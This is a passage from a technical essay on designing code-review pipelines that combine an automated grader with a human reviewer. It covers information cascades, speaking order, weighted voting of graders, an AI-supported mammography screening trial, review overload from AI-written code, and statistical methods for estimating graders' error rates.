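If the first grader passes a change, the odds are 4 to 1 that it is sound. If the second grader's own reading suggests a defect, that divides the odds by 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. The odds are still 1.7 to 1 that the change is sound, so a second grader who wants to be right passes it too. The same happens in reverse when the first grader flags. The second verdict is therefore always a copy of the first, and the team has paid for an opinion it never hears:

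| What the team learns | Chance that the first verdict is right |
|---|---|
| Second grader saw the first verdict and repeated it | 80% |
| Second grader judged separately and agreed | 90% |
| Second grader judged separately and disagreed | 63% |

If both kinds of error cost the same, the copying does no harm, because the first grader is more likely to be right even when the two disagree. It does harm when the costs are unequal. Suppose a miss costs $100 and rejecting a sound change costs $20, so the team should accept a change only if it is at least 83% likely to be sound. A pass from the first grader alone doesn't meet that threshold, and a copied second verdict adds no information, so the team has to reject everything, at an average loss of $10 a change. If the first verdict is hidden from the second grader, the team can accept the changes that both graders pass, which cuts the average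 loss by $2.60, to $7.40.

Economists call this an information cascade, which is unrelated to the cascades of graders described earlier. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a situation in which people's best choice no longer depends on their own information. In the paper's simplest model, people decide one after another whether to adopt something. Each has a private clue that is right with probability $p$, sees all the earlier decisions, and tosses a coin when the evidence is balanced. If the first two people make the same choice, the third should make it too, whatever their own clue suggests, and so should everyone after that. If the first two differ, their clues cancel out and the third person is in the same position as the first.

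Taking the decisions in pairs gives the probability that the group settles on the wrong answer:

$$\frac{(1-p)(2-p)}{p(1+p)+(1-p)(2-p)}.$$

When people choose in sequence and each sees the earlier choices, the group settles on the wrong option about 25% of the time if each person's own clue is right 70% of the time, however many people join the line. If nine people with equally reliable clues voted without seeing each other's choices, the majority would be wrong only 10% of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a study of transplant patients who refused good kidneys because earlier patients in the queue had refused them. A code reviewer could likewise reject a good change because an earlier reviewer had turned it down.

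In this model, the trouble arises because people see earlier decisions but not the clues behind them. If everyone could also see the clues, the group would eventually settle on the right answer. This suggests showing H the evidence A found, such as a failing test or the line that looks wrong, instead of just a pass or flag. Presentation also matters. *The message matters*, a study of computer aids for reading mammograms, reports that changing the program's yes-or-no recommendations affected how well people detected cancer when it was rare.

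### Who should speak first

When graders must hear each other's verdicts, the team can at least choose who goes first. *Information aggregation in debate* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2001) studies experts who speak in turn and want to appear well informed. Everyone later learns the truth and judges each expert by whether they were right. An expert who is right with probability $r$ reveals a private opinion only if the group's current probability estimate is between $1-r$ and $r$. Outside that range, a contrary opinion is more likely to be wrong than right, so the expert says what everyone expects.

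A strong expert who speaks early can therefore silence weaker ones. The traditional remedy is to have the least expert speak first. Ottaviani and Sørensen mention the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, where the lesser judges gave their opinions first in capital cases. The same order works for the two graders above, because if the 70% grader goes first, the 80% grader can still disagree, and the team hears both opinions.

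With more experts, the remedy can fail. In one of Ottaviani and Sørensen's examples, four experts are right about 62%, 64%, 74% and 83% of the time, and speak in that order. If the first two agree that a change is sound, the odds are 3 to 1 in its favour. The third expert's evidence can change the odds only by a factor of 2.8, so the third expert agrees with them whatever the evidence. The fourth expert's evidence can change the odds by a factor of 5, which is enough to overrule the first two.

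Suppose the first three experts all have evidence that the change is sound and the fourth has evidence that it isn't. Together, their evidence favours the change by 1.7 to 1. But nobody can tell what the third expert thought, so the group follows the fourth and rejects the change. If the fourth speaks before the third, the third's opinion becomes decisive and the group hears it. In this example, the wrong order lowers the group's accuracy by about two percentage points.

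Putting the less expert grader first isn't always best, even when there are only two. Suppose each change has a 75% chance of being sound, one grader is right 70% of the time and the other 80%, and both care about appearing well informed. If the 70% grader goes first, its evidence can't outweigh the 75% starting estimate, so it passes everything. The decision then depends on the 80% grader alone and is right 80% of the time. If the 80% grader goes first and flags a change, the chance that the change is sound drops to 43%. The 70% grader then has a reason to be honest, and its opinion decides the outcome. With this order, decisions are right 84.5% of the time overall.

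Ottaviani and Sørensen show that a group of five or more experts of similar ability may lose useful information no matter what order they speak in, and that making one of them more accurate can lead to worse decisions.

Recording verdicts separately and combining them afterwards avoids most of these problems. When the two outcomes are equally likely, all the graders reveal their evidence. When the starting estimate is 75%, a 70% grader protecting its reputation would still pass everything, so it works better to have the 80% grader give its verdict first. But if the 70% grader reported what it found in the code regardless of how likely defects were, separate verdicts would also be right 84.5% of the time. How the team rewards its graders matters as much as whether they see each other's verdicts. In the example, the concern about reputation applies mainly to H, because a program has no career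 to protect.

If H reads only the changes A passed, H can infer A's verdict on each one. To hide the verdict, a team could send H all the changes, passed and failed, mixed together and unlabelled. This would cost $13,500 more and raise the share of defective changes among those H reads from 1.2% to 5%. The team could then choose a rule for combining the two graders' verdicts based on how serious a missed defect would be.

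### Assigning readers in breast cancer screening

The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested a related arrangement. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening with AI support. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, the AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

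The main measure was interval cancers, which *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026) defines as cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives the final rates as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. The 12% in AusDoc's headline is the relative difference between these rates. With about 53,000 women in each group, that is roughly 82 cancers against 93, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial's conclusion was only that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse than having two radiologists read every mammogram.

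Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44% with AI support, close to the 50% maximum possible when at least one person reads every scan. Radiologists also detected 29% more cancers, and ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports no increase in the rate of false positives.

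If people's error rates were fixed, we would have expected a worse result. Suppose two people with H's rates read all 10,000 code changes and the pipeline rejected any change that either of them flagged. If only the 1,350 changes flagged by A's score got a second reader, readings would fall by 43%, from 20,000 to 11,350, but misses would rise from 5 to 14. When one reader's flag is enough to reject a change, removing second readings can't increase detections unless the remaining readers become more accurate.

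The increase in the trial therefore suggests that radiologists read differently when the AI had scored the scans. They may have used the score to decide where to look harder, and cancer would have been more common among the scans that scored 10. The trial can't separate these explanations because it compared two complete arrangements. Shared errors may also have contributed to the increase, since a second radiologist who misses the same cancers as the first adds little.

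The trial supports giving every item one human reader and using an automated score to decide which items get a second. It doesn't support letting a program accept items on its own, as Meta's RADAR does with low-risk code, because at least one radiologist read every scan. The researchers could also count most of the missed cancers within two years, whereas a missed bug may stay hidden or cause damage that nobody traces back to it. Breast cancer also looks much the same from year to year, while a new coding model may make mistakes that neither its reviewers nor the automated grader has seen.

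### More changes than people can read

When AI tools produce more code, reviewers have less time for each change. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines this at a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its goal in the tenth month. By then, total pull requests had grown 3.1-fold since early 2025 but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

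| | Before the goal | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Because there were three times as many pull requests, the number that received written human comments rose by about two thirds, even though their share nearly halved. The number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and approved roughly twice as many without comment. People seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for detailed review, and to have approved the rest or left it to the automated reviewer.

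The study doesn't show that reviewers missed more defects. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, although a team can undo a faulty change only after someone notices the fault. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that such measures miss many defects and maintenance problems. They also didn't measure how often reviewers caught a known defect. Reviewers who approved a change without comment might have read it carefully, or the automated reviewer might already have made the comments they would have written.

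Reviewers scrutinized at least some of the AI-written code. After adjusting for size, AI-written changes drew about 9% more human comments than other changes by the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer from first human review to completion. In 2026, the slowest tenth of changes with written human comments took at least 73 hours from start to finish, up from about 63 hours before the surge. The company kept up by letting more changes bypass this queue. It had many new code repositories and an unlimited budget for AI tools, so other companies may see a smaller rise in output.

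Developers elsewhere describe similar pressure. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) combines a survey with interviews of 24 developers who review a lot of code, and reports that the load can lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews. Those who used automated reviewers said the tools improved quality and speed, but didn't report finding it easier to keep up. Developers also worried about relying on the tools too much.

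Suppose H charges $10 for every change A passed but approves some of them without reading them. If H skips more than about 40% of these changes, H's check is not the cheapest design at any value of $m$. Either using A alone or rejecting everything costs less.

A team in this position may do better to send H only the 2,650 changes that A passed with low confidence, as in the earlier cascade. H catches about 74 of the 100 defects A missed that way. To catch as many by reading all 8,650 changes A passed, H would have to keep catching 74% of the defects while reading more than three times as many changes, most of them free of defects.

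## How precisely each grader's accuracy must be known

A team can measure H's catch rate on a test set and still not know how many defects H will catch among the changes A passed. Some decisions don't need that number. As explained earlier, the cheaper order for two graders depends only on each one's price and how often it flags changes. When the prices are far apart, a rough count of all flags, correct or not, is enough. H costs about $108 per flag, so when both graders must pass a change, A should go first unless it flags fewer than about 1 change in 5,400.

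Choosing between designs does require error rates, prevalence and costs, but only well enough to tell which design is cheaper.

### The break-even catch rate

As found earlier, having H check what A passed adds $95,050 in fees and wrongly rejected code to the cost of using A alone. A leaves 100 defects for H to find, so if H's conditional catch rate is $c'$, the check prevents $100c'm$ of damage. It beats A alone when

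$$c' > \frac{95{,}050}{100\,m}.$$

The last three columns give the saving over A alone if H's and A's misses are independent, correlate at 0.3 or overlap completely:

| Cost of a miss | Break-even | H catches 90% | H catches 72% | H catches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,200 | 79% | $12,950 | −$8,650 | −$35,050 |
| $2,000 | 48% | $84,950 | $48,950 | $4,950 |

At $2,000, H's check beats A alone in all three cases. Rejecting every change unread also costs less than A alone at that price, and H's check beats rejecting everything only if H catches more than 62% of A's misses. A team that knows only that H catches between 65% and 90% of them can therefore decide at $2,000, but not at $1,200.

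Mistakes cost least in the decisions that are hardest to get right. For example, if $m$ is $1,200 and H really catches 77% of A's misses, adding H is a mistake that costs only $2,650, less than 2% of the total.

The formula also depends on estimates of A's catch rate and $m$. If A caught 85% of defects instead of 80%, it would leave 75 for H to find, and the break-even rate at $1,200 would be 105%. No reviewer with H's price and false-flag rate would be worth adding. A given percentage error in $m$ has about the same effect as an equal percentage error in H's catch rate, so measuring H's catch rate to within two points helps little if the team knows $m$ only to within a factor of two.

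### Weighting the graders' votes

When several graders judge the same item, a team can use their accuracies to give some votes more weight than others. Nitzan and Paroush derived the best weights in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982). Suppose an item is equally likely to be sound or defective, both errors cost the same, and grader $i$ is right with probability $p_i$ on either kind of item, independently of the others. If the item is sound, everyone who passed it was right and everyone who flagged it was wrong. If it is defective, the reverse is true. The verdicts are therefore more likely to come from a sound item than a defective one by a factor of

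$$\prod_{i\,\text{passed}} \frac{p_i}{1-p_i} \;\times \prod_{i\,\text{flagged}} \frac{1-p_i}{p_i}.$$

The pipeline should accept the item when this factor is above 1. Taking logarithms turns the product into a vote, in which the pipeline accepts an item if the graders who passed it have more total weight than those who flagged it. Each grader's weight is

$$w_i = \log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}.$$

No other rule can be right more often, because this one picks the likelier explanation for every possible set of verdicts.

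Suppose three graders are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time. Their weights are 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41, so the two weaker graders can't outvote the strongest even when they agree. The weighted vote is right 90% of the time, and a simple majority is right 79.2% of the time. Under the simple majority, the two weaker graders wrongly overrule the strongest on 14.4% of items and rightly overrule it on 3.6%.

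Weak graders can still help if votes are weighted. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, consider two graders who are right 90% of the time and three who are right 60% of the time. One of the stronger graders alone is right 90% of the time, a simple majority of all five 87.7%, and a weighted vote 92.7%. In the weighted vote, the two stronger graders decide the result when they agree, and the other three break the tie when they don't.

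A grader's weight depends only on its own accuracy, but its influence also depends on the other graders. In another of Shapley and Grofman's examples, three graders are right 55%, 60% and 70% of the time, and the best rule is to follow the 70% grader. If the weakest improves to 65%, the best rule becomes a simple majority, but the group's accuracy rises only from 70% to 71.9%.

With more than two possible answers, the weight becomes $\log\frac{kp}{1-p}$, where $k$ is the number of wrong answers. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) explains this for panels of language models. With four wrong answers, a model that is right 40% of the time still gets a positive weight.

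In code review, a pass and a flag from the same grader carry different weights, and the total weight needed to accept a change depends on prevalence and costs. Suppose the team already has both verdicts on every change. If A passes a change and H flags it, the team should reject it when $m$ is above $95. If A flags it and H passes it, the team should reject it when $m$ is above $451. Between those figures, the team does best to follow H whenever the two disagree. At $m$ = $250, following H would still be best if H missed 18% of defects instead of 10%.

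### When the weights are wrong

The log-odds rule is best only if the team knows the graders' accuracies. In the example with graders at 90%, 60% and 60%, suppose the team mistakes one of the 60% graders for the 90% one and lets it overrule the other two. Decisions are then right only 60% of the time, 19 percentage points worse than a simple majority, which requires no accuracy estimates.

Smaller mistakes may do no harm. If the team estimates the two weaker graders correctly, it can estimate the 90% grader's accuracy at anything above 69% and still make the same decisions. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Stability of Weighted Majority Voting under Estimated Weights*, prove that the combined vote's accuracy changes in steps as one estimate changes. It stays constant until the error is large enough to change the outcome of some vote, then drops.

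One of their examples has four graders who are right 80%, 75%, 70% and 60% of the time. Working out the votes when the team misjudges only the 60% grader gives these steps:

| Team's estimate for the 60% grader | Accuracy of the weighted vote |
|---|---|
| 50% to 64% | 84.5% |
| 64% to 76% | 83.9% |
| 76% to 84% | 81.0% |
| 84% to 97% | 75.9% |
| Above 97% | 60.0% |

On the top step, the 60% grader never changes the outcome, so measuring its accuracy more precisely would waste money. Treating it as a 70% grader loses 0.6 points.

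Bai and colleagues conclude from their numerical results that underestimating a grader is usually safer than overestimating it. This is true of the 60% grader, but not always of the best one, the 80% grader. Accuracy falls to 76.5% if the team treats the 80% grader as a coin toss, but only to 80% if the team trusts it completely.

They also prove two results for estimates that are right on average. The team's expected accuracy, calculated from the estimates, equals the accuracy it achieves on average. And if each grader's true accuracy lies within $\delta_i$ of its estimate $\hat p_i$, the average loss from not knowing the true values is at most

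$$\frac{1-\omega}{2}\sum_i \frac{\delta_i}{1-\hat p_i},$$

where $\omega$ is the accuracy calculated from the estimates. For the four graders, with errors of up to five points each, the limit is 5.7 percentage points. A tighter version of the formula gives 5.0. Neither result covers a team that systematically overrates its graders, for example by testing them on easier items than they will see in use.

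Treating copies of one grader as independent gives that grader too much weight, much as overrating its accuracy does. Suppose three copies of an 80% grader vote alongside a person who is right 90% of the time. If each copy is weighted separately, their combined weight is 4.16 against the person's 2.20, so they always win and the vote is right 80% of the time. Shapley and Grofman suggest grouping graders whose errors are correlated into blocs, choosing the best rule within each bloc, and then weighting each bloc as one voter. The three copies would then have a combined weight of 1.39, and the person would decide the vote.

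### Learning accuracies from a few test items

Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, study what happens when a team has to estimate accuracy from tests. Each grader has judged $n$ items with known answers and got $k$ of them right. No single rule is best for every possible set of true accuracies, so they compare three ways of setting the weights:

- The plug-in rule puts the measured accuracy $k/n$ into the log-odds formula.
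- The linear rule uses $k/n - 1/2$.
- The Bayesian rule uses $\log\frac{\alpha+k}{\beta+n-k}$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe what the team believed before the test. Setting both to 1 treats every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely.

The plug-in rule is unreliable on short tests. A grader that is right 60% of the time has about an 8% chance of getting five out of five, and the rule would then give it infinite weight, enough to outvote all the graders without perfect scores combined. The linear rule would give the same grader a weight of 0.5, and the Bayesian rule would give it 1.79, the weight of a grader known to be right 86% of the time. *Unsupervised Opinion Aggregation* (2023) also suggests linear weights when few items have known answers.

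Berend and Kontorovich simulated five graders with accuracies of about 50%, 51%, 74%, 77% and 99.97%. With very short tests, the Bayesian rule did best, followed by the linear rule. From about 13 items per grader, the plug-in rule beat both. This case favours the plug-in rule, because giving infinite weight to a grader that is almost never wrong does little harm. When they drew the accuracies at random between 0 and 100%, the plug-in rule needed about 60 items per grader to overtake the linear one. The Bayesian rule did best throughout, as it must when its starting assumption matches how the accuracies were drawn.

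The linear rule can't give an outstanding grader enough weight. Suppose one grader is always right and two others are each right slightly more than 75% of the time. With linear weights, the two overrule the perfect grader whenever both are wrong, which happens about 1 time in 16. Berend and Kontorovich conjecture that this is the largest possible gap between linear and optimal weights when the accuracies are known. A loss of six percentage points matters more when the vote would otherwise never be wrong, as here, than when it would otherwise be right 80% of the time.

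A team needs fewer test items to make the right decision than to estimate each grader's weight accurately. One of Berend and Kontorovich's theorems guarantees, with 95% probability, that three graders' weights are all within 0.5 of their true values. This guarantee requires about 4,900 test items for a grader that is right 90% of the time. But if the team knows that the other two graders are right 60% of the time, it only has to establish that the first is above 69%. On a 20-item test, a 90% grader would score above 69% with 99.8% probability.

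### Deciding before the rate is known

Sometimes a team has to choose a design while H's catch rate is still in doubt. One approach is to compare each design's worst-case regret, which is the most it could cost beyond the design the team would have chosen had it known the rate. Suppose H catches somewhere between 50% and 90% of A's misses:

| Design | Worst-case regret, $m$ = $1,200 | Worst-case regret, $m$ = $2,000 |
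|---|---|---|
| A alone | $12,950 | $84,950 |
| H checks what A passes | $35,050 | $24,250 |
| Reject everything unread | $63,750 | $55,750 |

This method favours A alone at $1,200 and H's check at $2,000. It requires no probabilities, but it depends heavily on the range of catch rates considered. If the team could rule out catch rates below 70%, the worst-case regret of H's check at $1,200 would fall to $11,050, making it the better choice. A team that includes very unlikely catch rates to be safe may choose a design that is worse in nearly every realistic case.

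The team could also use a design that doesn't require knowing anything about H. If A reports its confidence, as in the earlier cascade, the team could reject the 2,650 low-confidence passes without sending them to H and accept the 6,000 high-confidence ones. At $m$ = $1,200, this would cost $92,160, less than using A alone and less than having H check all of A's passes, even if H catches 90% of the defects.

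If A gives only a pass or a flag, the team can pay for more labels. A label's value depends on whether it could change the team's choice. Suppose that at $m$ = $1,200 the team thinks H is equally likely to catch 90% or 72% of A's misses. Without more evidence, it should add H, because the average saving is $2,150. If the team knew the true rate, it would leave H out at 72% and avoid an $8,650 loss. Since it thinks that rate has a 50% chance, knowing the true rate is worth $4,325.

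A real test is worth less because it can mislead. Suppose the team has 20 known defects that A missed, and pays H $200 to read them, mixed in with ordinary changes so that H reads as usual. Bayes' rule shows that the team should add H if H catches at least 17, and use A alone otherwise. If H's true rate is 72%, the test leads the team to use A alone 85% of the time. If the true rate is 90%, the test wrongly leads it to drop H 13% of the time. The test's expected value is

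$$\tfrac12(0.853)(\$8{,}650) - \tfrac12(0.133)(\$12{,}950) \approx \$2{,}830.$$

The test is worth buying at H's fee of $200, and still would be if finding and preparing each defect cost another $130. A second test of any length could add at most about $1,500. These values assume the team reviews 10,000 changes. If it expected to review only 1,000 before A or the coding model changed, the test would be worth $283 and barely pay for itself.

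At $m$ = $2,000, the same test is worth nothing, because the team should add H whether the rate is 72% or 90%. The more usual approach, choosing a sample size to reach a target precision, would require as many labels at $2,000 as at $1,200. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) describes how to calculate the number of human labels needed to reach such a target when a language model's ratings supplement them.

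Cheap automated labels may not adequately replace human ones. *The RAT* (2026) tested whether a GPT-4o-mini judge could usefully add to 200 human-labelled samples of a question-answering system's work. The judge often accepted failures as successes, and the researchers concluded that even many of its labels couldn't replace a modest number of human ones.

### Simple rules and tuned rules

A simple majority needs no estimates of grader accuracy, and replacing it with a weighted vote often gains little. With three graders, the two methods give the same result unless the best grader outweighs the other two combined. If the other two are each right 80% of the time, the best would have to be right more than 94% of the time. A simple majority also has no weights that can go out of date when a new model starts making different mistakes.

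Tuning the weights helps more when the graders differ in accuracy. In simulations of six such graders, all independent, *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) found that learned weights beat equal ones. But weights can't correct mistakes the graders share, and weighting by accuracy helped Kohli's panel little, even with access to the true labels.

A team with plenty of labels could estimate the chance of a defect separately for every combination of verdicts, which can capture patterns that weights can't. In one of Shapley and Grofman's examples, one of three graders is certain to be wrong on each item, though nobody knows which, and the other two are usually right. A unanimous verdict is then always wrong, so the best rule is to reverse it. But seven graders who each pass or flag an item can produce 128 combinations, and some may never appear in the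 labelled sample.

Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, compared the two approaches using seven language-model judges, four benchmarks and different numbers of labels. Simpler methods, which combine the judges' scores without a separate estimate for each combination, had lower error than the full table in 16 of 20 cases, and the difference was statistically clear in 11. In artificial data where the answer depended on how six judges' outputs combined, the full table's error fell from 0.224 to 0.061 once there were enough labels to cover the combinations. Zhu and colleagues recommend using the more complex method only when it improves results on held-out labels, though holding out labels leaves fewer for fitting the rule.

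Dropping weak graders is another way to simplify, but whether it helps depends on whether the team wants accurate verdicts or good probabilities. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, tested panels of 38 to 174 judges, using half of each dataset to set the weights and correct the resulting probabilities. Keeping only the best judges could improve raw accuracy, but it made the probabilities worse. Using only the top five raised the log loss, a penalty for misplaced confidence, by 19% to 123% compared with using the full panel. A team whose pipeline escalates changes according to their chance of being defective needs good probabilities, so it has more reason to keep the weak judges.

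Li also points out that a grader that is right 30% of the time is as informative as one that is right 70% of the time, because the team can reverse its verdicts. Bai and colleagues would ignore such a grader, since a malicious one could start telling the truth, and its reversed verdicts would then push the vote the wrong way. Reversal is safer for a fixed program that errs consistently than for a grader that can adapt.

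Berend and Kontorovich's Bayesian weights let a team move gradually from a simple majority vote to one weighted by test results. Suppose the team expects any new grader to be right about 80% of the time and sets $\alpha$ to 4 and $\beta$ to 1. Before any testing, every grader has a weight of 1.39, so the vote is a simple majority. If one of three graders then gets 18 of 20 test items right and the other two get 12, the weights become 1.99, 0.58 and 0.58. The best grader now outweighs the other two combined and decides every vote.

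## Measuring graders' error rates

To estimate a grader's catch and false-flag rates, a team compares the grader's verdicts with reference labels, which are verdicts the team treats as correct. Good reference labels for code take a lot of work to produce, because someone has to establish whether each change is defective. Many teams therefore measure something easier, such as how often the grader agrees with people.

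### Agreement is not an error rate

*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) tested how closely 54 language models matched human graders. Three people and each model scored the same 1,994 answers as 0, 0.5 or 1 by comparing each with a known correct answer. Thirty-six models passed the first test, which required a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score. But a model's scores can correlate well with people's scores and still be much lower. In one of the paper's illustrations, a model that scores 0.3 points lower than people has a correlation of 0.95 with them, but only moderate agreement with their exact scores.

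The second test used Cohen's kappa, which measures how often two graders give the same score, with an allowance for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}.$$

$P_o$ is the share of items on which two graders agree, and $P_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each score. The human graders' average kappa with each other was 0.801. A model passed if its kappa was less than one standard deviation below the human average, and 27 models passed. GPT-4o failed with a kappa of 0.728, despite a correlation of 0.818.

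For four of the 27 models, agreement with the people was more than one standard deviation above the human average. Han and colleagues can't say whether these models are more accurate than a typical person or ignore subtleties that people reasonably disagree about.

Even a kappa calculated against the truth would not give a team the two error rates it needs. Grader A's kappa on the 10,000 code changes is 0.39. A grader that caught 40% of defects and falsely flagged 2.7% of sound changes would have the same kappa, but it would miss 300 defects, compared with A's 100, and wrongly reject about 260 changes, compared with A's 950. Kappa also depends on how common defects are. If half the changes were defective, A's kappa would be 0.70 with the same error rates.

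The reference labels may also be wrong. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) used a test suite with 54 directories of code-quality cases. Human experts scored 15 of them, and a model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39. The paper acknowledges that its agreement figures mostly measure agreement with that model.

A small error rate in the labels can badly distort the results when defects are rare. Suppose the team takes H's verdicts as the truth. H flags 925 of the 10,000 changes, but only 450 of those are defective. A flags about 408 of the 925, so its catch rate appears to be 44% instead of 80%. Shared mistakes make A look more accurate than it is. If A and the labeler both miss a defect, the team counts it as a sound change that A correctly passed.

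### Misses that nobody sees

Some pipelines never produce the labels a team needs to measure error rates. If H reads only the changes A flagged, the team learns how many of those flags were right but nothing about the 100 defects A passed. If H reads only the changes A passed, the team learns nothing about A's false flags.

Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, show how to calculate what can be proved from a set of labels when the remaining items could have any label. Suppose the team has perfect labels for every change A flagged, and 400 of those changes are defective. Anywhere from none to all of the other 8,650 changes could be defective, so A's catch rate could be anywhere from 4.4% to 100%.

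To narrow this range, the team has to audit a random sample of the changes A passed. Reviews chosen to prevent losses, as in the earlier rankings, are not a random sample, but the team can still use them if it gave every change a known chance of selection. For example, if it read one in five changes from a pile, it should count each defect it found there as five when estimating the total.

An audit of 1,000 passed changes would find about 12 defects. Allowing for chance, all 8,650 passed changes would then contain roughly 54 to 181 defects, which puts A's catch rate between 69% and 88%. That range may be narrow enough to choose a design, but 12 defects are too few to measure H's conditional catch rate, which requires H's verdicts on defects that A missed.

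For a rate near $p$ measured on $n$ defects, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

If H catches about 90% of A's misses and the team wants to estimate that rate to within 10 points, $n$ has to be about 35. Finding 35 defects takes about 3,000 audited changes, each with a reliable reference label. At H's price of $10 per change, the labels would cost $30,000, about a third of what H would charge to read everything A passed. They would probably cost more, because they have to be more accurate than H's own verdicts. A margin of five points would take 138 defects, more than the 100 in the pile.

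The formula is also rough for small samples. If H caught 32 of 35 defects, a more accurate 95% interval is about 78% to 97%.

This changes the value of the 20-defect test described earlier, which was worth about $2,830 when $m$ was $1,200. A random audit would have to cover about 1,730 changes to find 20 defects that A missed, which would cost $17,300 at $10 a label. The test is worthwhile only if the team already has the defects, for example from bug reports. But reported bugs aren't a random sample, since users are more likely to notice a crash than a slow data leak.

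### Auditing where the defects are

If A reports its confidence, the team can find more defects per audited pass by sampling A's low-confidence passes. In the earlier cascade, A's 6,000 high-confidence passes contained 18 defects and its 2,650 low-confidence passes contained 82, so the team could find 35 defects by auditing about 1,130 low-confidence passes. However, this audit measures H's catch rate only on the low-confidence passes. If H caught 90% of the defects there and nobody audited the high-confidence passes, H's catch rate across all of A's misses could be anywhere from 74% to 92%.

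It is safer to sample from both piles and weight the results by the size of each pile. Choi and colleagues point out that this works even if the confidence scores are badly calibrated, because the scores only divide the items into groups. If $N_j$ is the size of a group and $\theta_j$ is the share of its items that are defective, the most precise estimate of the total comes from dividing the labels in proportion to

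$$N_j\sqrt{\theta_j(1-\theta_j)}.$$

This is called Neyman allocation. For A's passes, it puts 58% of the labels in the hesitant pile. An audit of 1,000 changes would then estimate the number of missed defects as precisely as a simple random audit of 1,380. The team doesn't know $\theta_j$ in advance, so it would first need to estimate it with a small pilot audit.

Dividing labels poorly among confidence groups can produce a larger error than simple random sampling. Choi and colleagues simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, of which the model had answered 80.5% correctly. When 200 labels were divided according to group size, the typical error was 2.46 percentage points. Dividing them equally raised it to 4.56 points, because many labels went to groups with few answers. A simple random sample would have an error of about 2.8 points.

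### Correcting the flag rate

Once a team knows A's error rates, it can estimate prevalence from A's flags alone. If a share $\pi$ of changes are defective, A flags a share $q$ made up of caught defects and false flags:

$$q = \pi c + (1-\pi) f.$$

Solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi = \frac{q-f}{c-f}.$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. It subtracts the grader's false-positive rate from the share of changes the grader flags, then divides the result by the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. Grader A flags 13.5% of the changes, and its true rates are 80% for true positives and 10% for false positives. The estimated share of changes that should be flagged is therefore (0.135 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10), or 5%.

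The estimate is very sensitive to the false-flag rate when defects are rare. If the team believes that A falsely flags 8% of sound changes when the true rate is 10%, the estimate rises to 0.055/0.72, or 7.6%, which adds 264 defects that don't exist. A mistake in the catch rate changes the estimate much less. If the team believes that A catches 85% of defects when it actually catches 80%, the estimate falls to 4.7%.

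*Noisy but Valid* (2026) applies the same relationship in reverse, converting a limit on real failures into a limit on how often the grader flags a failure. A team that will accept a coding model only if fewer than 3% of its changes are defective would check that the grader flags fewer than 12.1% of them, with an allowance for chance. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most pipelines treat the grader's verdicts as the truth or rely on remedies such as asking the grader several times, without modeling its errors.

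The correction also works on fallible human labels. H flagged 925 changes, including about 408 of the 1,350 that A flagged, so when the team took H's verdicts as the truth, A seemed to catch only 44% of defects. Correcting both of H's counts for H's own error rates gives 500 defects, of which A caught 400, and this yields the right catch rate of 80%. Choi and colleagues note that the correction requires A and H to err independently. If their misses correlated at 0.3, the formula would put A's catch rate at 84%.

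Sampling error is the other difficulty. Suppose the team estimates $c$ from $n_1$ defective changes, $f$ from $n_0$ sound ones and $q$ from $M$ automated verdicts. The variance of the estimate is approximately

$$\frac{1}{(c-f)^2}\left[\frac{q(1-q)}{M}+\frac{\pi^2c(1-c)}{n_1}+\frac{(1-\pi)^2f(1-f)}{n_0}\right].$$

Collecting more automated verdicts shrinks only the first term. With 100 labelled changes of each kind and 10,000 verdicts from A, the 5% estimate would have a margin of error of about plus or minus eight percentage points, almost all of it from uncertainty in the false-flag rate.

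### Combining human labels with automated verdicts

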